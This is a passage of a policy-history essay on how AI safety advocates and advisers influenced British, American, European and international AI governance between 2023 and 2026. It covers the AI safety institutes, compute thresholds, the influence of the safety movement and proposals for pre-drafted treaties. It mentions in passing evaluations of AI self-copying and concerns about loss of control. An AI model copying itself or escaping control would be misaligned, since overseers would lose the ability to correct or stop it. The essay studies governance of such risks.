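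Warnings of extinction got leaders' attention, but hardly any measure adopted in 2023 depended on believing them. People who feared extinction often emphasised other dangers when they made proposals. Amodei and Hogarth, for example, stressed nearer threats such as biological weapons. Security has been the most lasting justification in Britain and America, where both institutes now emphasise it. The focus on security has also made it easier to present AI as a contest between states, which is an argument for building AI faster as well as for testing it.

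### The case that individuals mattered

British policy changed within twelve weeks. In their white paper of 29 March 2023, ministers called specific action on foundation models premature. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, by 18 June they had announced a summit and put the taskforce under Hogarth, who had signed the pause letter. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out before the white paper, so neither release can by itself explain why the government changed course afterwards.

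Clifford and Rajkumar also helped to shape the taskforce's eventual design, which matched ideas that specialists already held, including Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for state teams and ARC's tests. A government responding only to public alarm could have chosen a new regulator, a public inquiry or a voluntary code.

But governments take months to write a white paper, and this one largely continued a policy paper of July 2022, so ministers may already have begun to doubt its position when they published it. The change was still real, even if it began earlier than the dates suggest, because the drafters had considered language models and explained why they did not want to regulate them yet.

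### The case that they did not

ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed major governments, including many without advisers like Clifford. The G7 and the OECD also began work on generative AI in 2023, as Ulnicane describes. The heads of the leading companies were also warning of catastrophe, so a prime minister had little need for an adviser to persuade him to listen.

Sunak also had his own reasons to act. He wanted growth from technology at a time of weak productivity, and Gill noted that a British government would want to show a flexible alternative to the EU's rules after Brexit. The main ideas were not new in Westminster either. According to Ritchie and colleagues, in 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a global summit in London, though on the ethical use of AI, and the government's 2021 AI strategy proposed future work on catastrophic risks.

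Somebody else might also have supplied the design. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* reproduces the think tank's plan for a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, that would test and control AI and become the "brain" of British and international regulators. If Clifford and Hogarth had stayed in the private sector, Sunak could have taken a similar plan from people he already knew of.

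These facts explain very well why Britain acted, but less well why it chose the policies it did, because governments with the same worries chose different ones. The G7 wrote a code of conduct. Macron also wanted international influence, but he concentrated on investment and fought binding rules for foundation models. Cédric O, one of the best-connected people in the French debate, sided with him. The comparison suggests that entrepreneurs may have influenced which policies governments chose. But France also had a promising developer of its own to protect, while Britain's best-known AI company already belonged to Google, so Macron might have ignored a French counterpart to Clifford.

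The choice of host seems to have affected international texts too. *AI Safety* (2024) compares the Bletchley Declaration with one that 29 members of the Global Partnership on AI issued in New Delhi six weeks later. Many of the same governments took part, but the second declaration was more favourable to innovation and implied that some compromise on safety might be necessary. China did not belong to the partnership, but its absence is unlikely to explain the milder language on safety. The hosts and their drafters are a better explanation, which supports the view that Clifford and Black influenced what governments said at Bletchley.

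### What the evidence can settle

No case from 2023 clearly passes all four tests of influence: a proposal ready in time, a real commitment, traces in official texts, and a good reason to think that governments would otherwise have acted differently.

FLI's European campaign comes close. FLI had legal text before ChatGPT's release, and its article numbers match those in a French draft, though FLI may have taken the numbers from French plans. ARC had a working but immature method, and its test for self-copying appeared in American and European documents. Biden's order borrows a phrase from *Frontier AI Regulation*, but officials could have written much the same reporting rules without the paper.

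The British advisers committed more than most of the entrepreneurs, but the textual evidence of their influence is the weakest, because no published draft or memo shows who first suggested changing the taskforce's purpose. Influence is also hard to prove in Washington, where the documents are better but the change in policy was less striking.

Cheung (2025) attributes the British change to a perceived crisis. She suggests that the power to set the digital agenda is becoming a distinct kind of power, which can reduce or worsen the technology's effects. Her study is good evidence that framing mattered, but it does not identify any one person as indispensable. Sunak heard the same description of the threat from scientists, company heads and advisers within a few weeks.

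Her conclusion also raises the question of whom an agenda serves. Cheung (2024) argued in an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, that governments should define "the public" before they regulate in its name. British ministers gave the AI Safety Institute a public-interest mission, but chose its priorities mainly with security officials and AI specialists.

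Internal government papers could show more about how much individuals mattered. Advice to Sunak between the white paper and 7 June would show who proposed a summit, and the taskforce's original business case would show whether officials had planned tests for extreme risks before Clifford and Rajkumar worked on it. If they had, the advisers probably carried out an existing plan. If the taskforce's purpose changed after a memo from one of the advisers, the case for individual influence would be much stronger. In Washington, dated drafts of the executive order would show whether the 10^26 threshold came before or after RAND's September testimony. The British government normally transfers its papers to the National Archives after 20 years, and Americans can start requesting Biden's presidential records in 2030, though some advice may stay closed for longer.

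In the meantime, the most useful comparisons would be with countries of similar wealth and ambition that had few such advisers, or that had the scientists but not the advisers. Canada is a promising example. Bengio and Hinton both built their careers there, but its government did not announce a safety institute until 2024. This suggests that eminent scientists were not enough without someone inside government to turn their warnings into funding, although the Canadian government was also occupied with an AI bill it had introduced in 2022.

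Until the papers are available, most of the detail comes from people who took part, and their accounts need to be treated with caution. TIME reports that Sunak brought up the summit at the May 2023 meeting, whereas Ritchie and colleagues report that the company heads argued for one led by Britain. Both could have happened in one conversation, but the first account makes Sunak the initiator and the second gives more credit to the companies. Ritchie and colleagues worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had sent staff into the technology department, and Anderljung was the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

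Participants can also change what they count as success. A week after the Bletchley summit, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the results were probably at the upper end of what the organisers had hoped for in the summer. Yet in June Sunak had reportedly hoped for a global regulator. The organisers may have sensibly lowered their expectations as they learned what was possible, but someone who heard only Clifford's November account would not know that expectations had once been higher.

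On present evidence, the advisers probably had little effect on whether Britain responded but substantially changed the form and speed of its response. Any one of them was probably easier to replace than the group as a whole. A different investor might have chaired the taskforce but would still have had to recruit, in the summer of 2023, from the same few companies, institutes and donor-funded programmes.

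### Why much of the influence faded

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis covering 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) examines why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the US or China. Kalish treats the movement as an "epistemic community", a network of experts with shared beliefs about a problem and its remedies. It had many features of a successful epistemic community, but its aims conflicted with the two governments' competition for power. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but partisan division and pressure for deregulation later prevailed. China's government supported principles of AI ethics and gave some of the experts official roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

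Rivalry between the United States and China explains why a pause or a treaty got nowhere, and why American senators went from talking about licences in 2023 to talking about beating China in 2025. But the rivalry already existed when Biden signed his executive order on AI, so it does not explain everything. Advocates of faster development also worked hard to make it the main consideration. They were policy entrepreneurs too, with a simpler message and much more money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an advertisement that told Trump "America Must Win the AI War", and an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen that called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

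Kalish's verdict also needs some updating. In February 2025 Chinese organisations launched an association that describes itself as the counterpart of foreign safety institutes, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China had begun to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks. In the US, Trump's order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process focused on cyberattacks, though the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the process voluntary, contested and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead. Testing continued in a form that served American power, so anyone who hoped in 2023 that it would lead to joint limits has less reason to be satisfied.

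People in the movement disagree about what they should have done differently. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, thought they had asked for binding rules too soon, because such rules impose costs immediately while their benefits depend on dangers that have not yet appeared. Dire warnings can also damage the credibility of those who make them if nothing happens for some years. SB 1047, the failed California bill, had left organised opponents ready for the next attempt. Leicht considered the safety institutes the main success, because they built expertise without provoking much resistance, and wished that advocates had concentrated on funding and protecting them.

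He was largely right about the institutes and the opposition, judging by the next two years. The institutes outlived the governments that founded them, and the opposition now has its own well-funded political committees. He was too pessimistic about legislation. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the year after SB 1047 failed, and New York and Illinois followed. The failed bill may have made opponents stronger, but it also gave legislators something to revise. His example of an exaggerated danger also looks weaker now. He wrote that evidence of limited biological risk had hurt the credibility of people who stressed it, but five months later Anthropic tightened its safeguards against that risk.

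*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that good policies already exist and that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The latter claim is an estimate, but the essay gives some counts. Of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI governance, 518 mentioned cyber risks, 15 mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned an AI "takeover". Forty members of the US Congress, about 7 percent, had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay therefore calls for more money for meetings with officials and less for research, and it acknowledges an interest, since CeSIA does this work.

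Counting words misses people who describe the same danger in other terms, as most of the successful campaigns of 2023 did. But the essay is right that a good proposal achieves nothing unless a politician wants it. In 2023 leaders were unusually willing to listen, but the more ambitious proposals were unfinished. By December 2026 Congress had three detailed bills, but none had majority support.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone suggests working on both problems at once. She accepts that political interest will rise and fall. She would keep making the case for safety, but in quiet periods she would also pursue measures that serve a government's other aims, such as monitoring AI capabilities or preparing for attacks on infrastructure, and write blueprints for regulation that is impossible now but might become possible after an incident. Her own 2021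 proposal for state monitoring supports this advice, because a government was willing to act on it two years later.

### Agreements prepared before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, applies the same idea to treaties. It argues that binding international rules are close to impossible while the US and China compete and companies far outspend regulators, but that a crisis might briefly change this. It recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Each would have a fixed purpose and core obligations, parts that governments could adapt to the kind of crisis, and existing bodies ready to enforce it. The report also recommends giving safety institutes formal duties in an emergency.

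Wilkinson and colleagues take as their precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly in cooling. American officials had led the drafting years earlier, so negotiators could move quickly once enough countries were willing. The report's other cases support the emphasis on preparation. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments worked through central banks and the G20, which already existed. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had little enforcement power, governments blamed one another, and few lasting international arrangements followed. Wilkinson and colleagues also give policy entrepreneurs a role after a crisis, in holding coalitions together so that governments do not reverse the reforms.

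The events of 2023 support much of this. Governments turned to tests that somebody had already tried, and the pause letter was weaker because nobody had worked out how to verify a pause. FLI's draft articles for the AI Act came closest to a ready-made text. Negotiators kept the principle that developers should have duties but replaced most of the details, which is a good reason to write such drafts in parts that can be kept or dropped separately.

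A finished proposal was not enough, however. In October 2023 *Taking control* (2023) gave the Bletchley organisers sample wording and a timetable. It proposed a second summit within three months, at which leaders would present a treaty creating a multinational AI safety organisation and a global cap on the computing power used in training, perhaps at 10^24 operations. Governments adopted none of it. The suggested cap was a tenth of the threshold the EU soon chose for its strictest duties. It was also probably below what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, so accepting it would have meant declaring existing products too large.

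The comparison with Kigali has two other weaknesses. The Kigali Amendment changed the Montreal Protocol, which nearly every country had already joined, and AI has no such treaty to amend. Hydrofluorocarbons also stay the same from year to year, whereas a limit on computing power can become obsolete as developers learn to train better models with less. A draft AI agreement would therefore need regular revision, and funders would have to be willing to pay for work that may never be used.

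The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was an early and fairly mild test of the theory. It led to a UN inquiry and speeches at the Security Council, but Trump rejected a global approach and no treaty followed. Wilkinson and colleagues could reasonably answer that it was the wrong kind of crisis, since they expect cooperation mainly when the harm is obvious and falls on all the major powers alike. Preparing agreements in advance takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if such a crisis never comes. But in 2023 public attention was enough to produce two testing institutes and a European law without any disaster, so advocates should also have proposals ready that a single government can adopt.
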